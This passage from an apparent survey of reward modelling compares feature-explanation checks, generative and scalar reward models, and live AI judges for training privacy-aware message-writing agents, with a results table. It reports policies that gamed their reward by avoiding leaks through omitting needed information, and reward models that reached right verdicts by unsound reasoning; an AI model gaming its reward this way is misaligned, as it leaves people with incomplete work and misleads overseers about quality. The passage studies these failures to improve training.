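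Developers can also look for a bias and train against it. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest which features a reward model rewards. They checked each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Between 38% and 48% of the suggestions passed both checks, so many of the explanations were wrong or incomplete. When a confirmed feature had nothing to do with quality, they added it to the losing response in human-labelled pairs and retrained the reward model on those pairs, to teach it not to favour the feature. This made the reward models more robust on reward-hacking benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't test policies trained with the reward models.

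### Written reasoning and live judges

Most of the reward models so far have been scalar models, which return only a number. A generative reward model takes more compute but can write out relevant information about a topic before it outputs a preference. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) compared the two types using Llama 3.1 8B. To train the generative version, they sampled several chains of reasoning for each labelled pair and used DPO to favour chains that reached the labelled winner over chains that didn't.

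On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the scalar and generative models both scored around 74%, while the same Llama model used as a judge without further training scored about 68%. The generative model did better on unfamiliar data. After training only on maths, coding and logic, it picked the better answer on 87% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs, whereas the scalar model did worse than chance. These results use a majority vote over 32 chains of reasoning. Mahan and colleagues didn't train any policies, so they couldn't test whether the advantage holds when a policy is optimised against the reward model.

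Their training method also rewards any reasoning that leads to the right label, a weakness that Lai and colleagues later found in RRM-32B. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on verdicts alone, the share of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts that had unsound reasons rose from 40% to 47%. Rewarding the model only when both the verdict and the reasons were right reduced that share to 29%, and policies trained against models rewarded this way improved more consistently.

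A developer can also query an AI judge during reinforcement learning instead of training a reward model. *PrivacyAlign* compares the two approaches by training agents to write messages using private information, such as emails and calendars. A good message includes what the recipient needs and leaks nothing sensitive. The first approach uses the method described earlier, in which an untrained judge reads people's comments on two reference responses. The second uses a generative reward model trained on people's preferences and leak labels. The judge, the reward model and the policy all started from the same weights. The table gives the share of messages that leaked something, omitted something relevant, or did neither.

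| Policy | Reward during training | Leaked | Omitted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | No training | 63.0% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| | Trained reward model | 35.1% | 60.1% | 25.8% |
| | Judge with human comments | 40.8% | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | No training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| | Trained reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| | Judge with human comments | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
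| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | No training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| | Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| | Judge with human comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The judge with human comments produced the best policy in each case. This result depended on the comments, because the same judge without them made the policies worse than they were before training. The trained reward models had looked good before policy training, matching people's preferences on 77% to 83% of held-out comparisons. But the policies trained against them learned to avoid leaks by leaving things out, and the accuracy figures did not reveal this problem.

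The comparison isn't quite fair to the trained reward model. The team trained it without the written comments, and without omission labels because people had marked too few omissions. The graders also resembled the winning reward, since they were AI judges that read human comments. With those comments on the other reference response, AI judges agreed with the researchers' own leak labels at a kappa of 0.54, up from 0.45 without comments. The paid annotators' majority vote reached 0.62. Training the reward model on omissions too might close much of the gap.

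The options also differ in how much computation and annotation they need. *PrivacyAlign* sampled four responses per prompt and compared every pair in both orders, which takes 12 calls to a judge or generative reward model. A scalar reward model needs only four short passes, one per response, and generates no text. Using Mahan's 32 votes for each of the six pairs would take 192 written judgements per prompt. The judge with comments was also limited to the 1,150 training prompts that people had annotated, with about 2.5 annotators each. A trained reward model therefore remains the practical choice when the policy will train on hundreds of thousands of prompts.
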